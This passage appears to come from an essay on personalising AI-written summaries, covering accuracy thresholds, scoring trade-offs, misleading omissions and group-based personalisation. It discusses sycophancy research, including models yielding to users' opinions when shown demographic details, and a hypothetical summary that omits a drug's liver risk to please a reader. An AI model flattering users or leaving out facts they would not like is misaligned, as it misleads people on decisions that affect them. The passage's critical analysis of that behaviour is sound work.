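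A summary's statements should be true for everyone, but which true statements it includes can vary between users, so it doesn't fit neatly into the last two proposals. Tone isn't entirely separate from content either. Kelley and Riedl acknowledge that a sympathetic, heavily hedged response may sound like agreement even when a careful reading shows that it isn't.

A developer also has to decide how to combine the personal and shared parts. One way is to add them together:

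score = personal value + λ × accuracy

Here λ sets how much accuracy counts. Suppose a reader values a misleading summary at 9 and an accurate one at 6, and the summaries have accuracy scores of 0.5 and 1. With λ = 4, the misleading summary wins by 11 to 10. With λ = 10, the accurate one wins by 16 to 14. But if another reader values the misleading summary at 12 and the accurate one at 6, the misleading summary wins by 17 to 16 even with λ = 10. For any fixed λ, a strong enough preference can outweigh the difference in accuracy.

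The alternative is to set a minimum accuracy, such as 0.9, and give each reader their favourite among the summaries that reach it. A reader then won't get the misleading one, however strongly they prefer it. This fits the idea of shared limits better, but it depends on measuring accuracy well. If the measure checks only whether each sentence is true, a summary that leaves out whatever the reader wouldn't like can still pass.

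Sun and colleagues built a version of such a limit into the model itself. A user's history changes the model's internal numbers, and a classifier estimates the probability that the history is distorting a factual answer. If this probability exceeds a threshold, the system subtracts the change, and the model answers as it would for anyone. On a test that mixed factual questions with questions about the user, this method and two gentler versions improved the overall score by more than 50% on average. The method would be harder to apply to a summary, because the same history can improve the choice of facts and distort the explanation of one of them.

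### When leaving out a fact misleads

Suppose a medical review finds that a drug prevents two migraines a month but causes serious liver damage in 1 in 200 patients. A reader's profile shows that they like short, positive summaries and have little interest in side effects. The system writes that the drug works well and that most patients in the trials were satisfied. Both statements are true, and the reader is pleased.

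The summary is still misleading if it leaves the reader thinking the drug is safe. A reader who assumed a risk of 1 in 10,000 before reading it probably still does, and that estimate is 50 times too low. A pharmacist who already knows the risk could read the same summary without being misled.

A shared rule could therefore forbid summaries that leave the reader with a false belief the full text would have corrected, at least about anything that affects an important decision. The rule would be the same for everyone, but applying it would require information about the reader, the k in Peyrard's formula. If the system doesn't know whether the reader is aware of the liver risk, it should mention the risk. Reading about it would take a pharmacist a few seconds, whereas leaving it out could seriously harm a patient.

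Bhattacharjee and colleagues already treat omission as a possible form of inappropriate agreement, so developers can test for it. But a 100-word summary has to leave out nearly everything, and somebody must decide which omissions matter. This is fairly easy for liver damage but harder for tariffs, because people disagree about how much jobs and prices should count.

In such cases, it matters whether the reader knows what the summary leaves out. Someone who asks how tariffs have affected factory jobs knows that the answer may not cover prices, but someone who asks how tariffs have affected the country expects a broader answer. If the system limits that answer to jobs because of past conversations and doesn't say so, the reader can easily mistake it for a complete one. The system could cover both jobs and prices, with more detail on jobs, or state that it has focused on jobs. Either would keep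 most of the benefit of personalisation while making the choice visible.

### Groups as a middle level

A system can also adapt to a group, such as newly diagnosed patients, rather than to each person. This needs less personal data and gives new users a better starting point than the overall average. In Chan's test, GPT-5.2 provided 50.5% of the requested help when given the earlier requests of another reader with a similar profile. It did equally well when given the reader's own earlier requests about another review, so much of the benefit may not depend on data about the individual. The test didn't include a comparison with a randomly chosen reader's requests, so the similar profile may not have mattered either.

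Grouping users risks stereotyping them, because the majority's preferences can override the minority's, as they can in a shared model. If 70% of nurses want a summary to include drug doses, the other 30% will keep getting the wrong summary until the system learns something about them as individuals. Kirk and colleagues warn that profiling also puts people into categories without their consent and can oversimplify who they are.

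Demographic groups look like a particularly unpromising basis for personalisation. Chan and colleagues found that age, sex, education and health literacy didn't predict who gained from personalised summaries, though a study of 50 people could easily miss small differences. Yet models respond to such details even when they don't justify a different response. In one of Kelley and Riedl's experiments, randomly chosen demographic facts made a model more open to the user's opinion in 84% of comparisons when the user challenged its argument. Neutral text unrelated to the user had no effect.

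Groups based on purpose and knowledge are more closely related to what a summary should contain, and people can choose their own group. A medical website could offer one summary for patients deciding on a treatment and another for clinicians checking the evidence. A patient who wants the technical details could open the clinicians' version. Researchers could compare the two without access to anyone's account, and would soon notice if the patients' version left out the liver damage.
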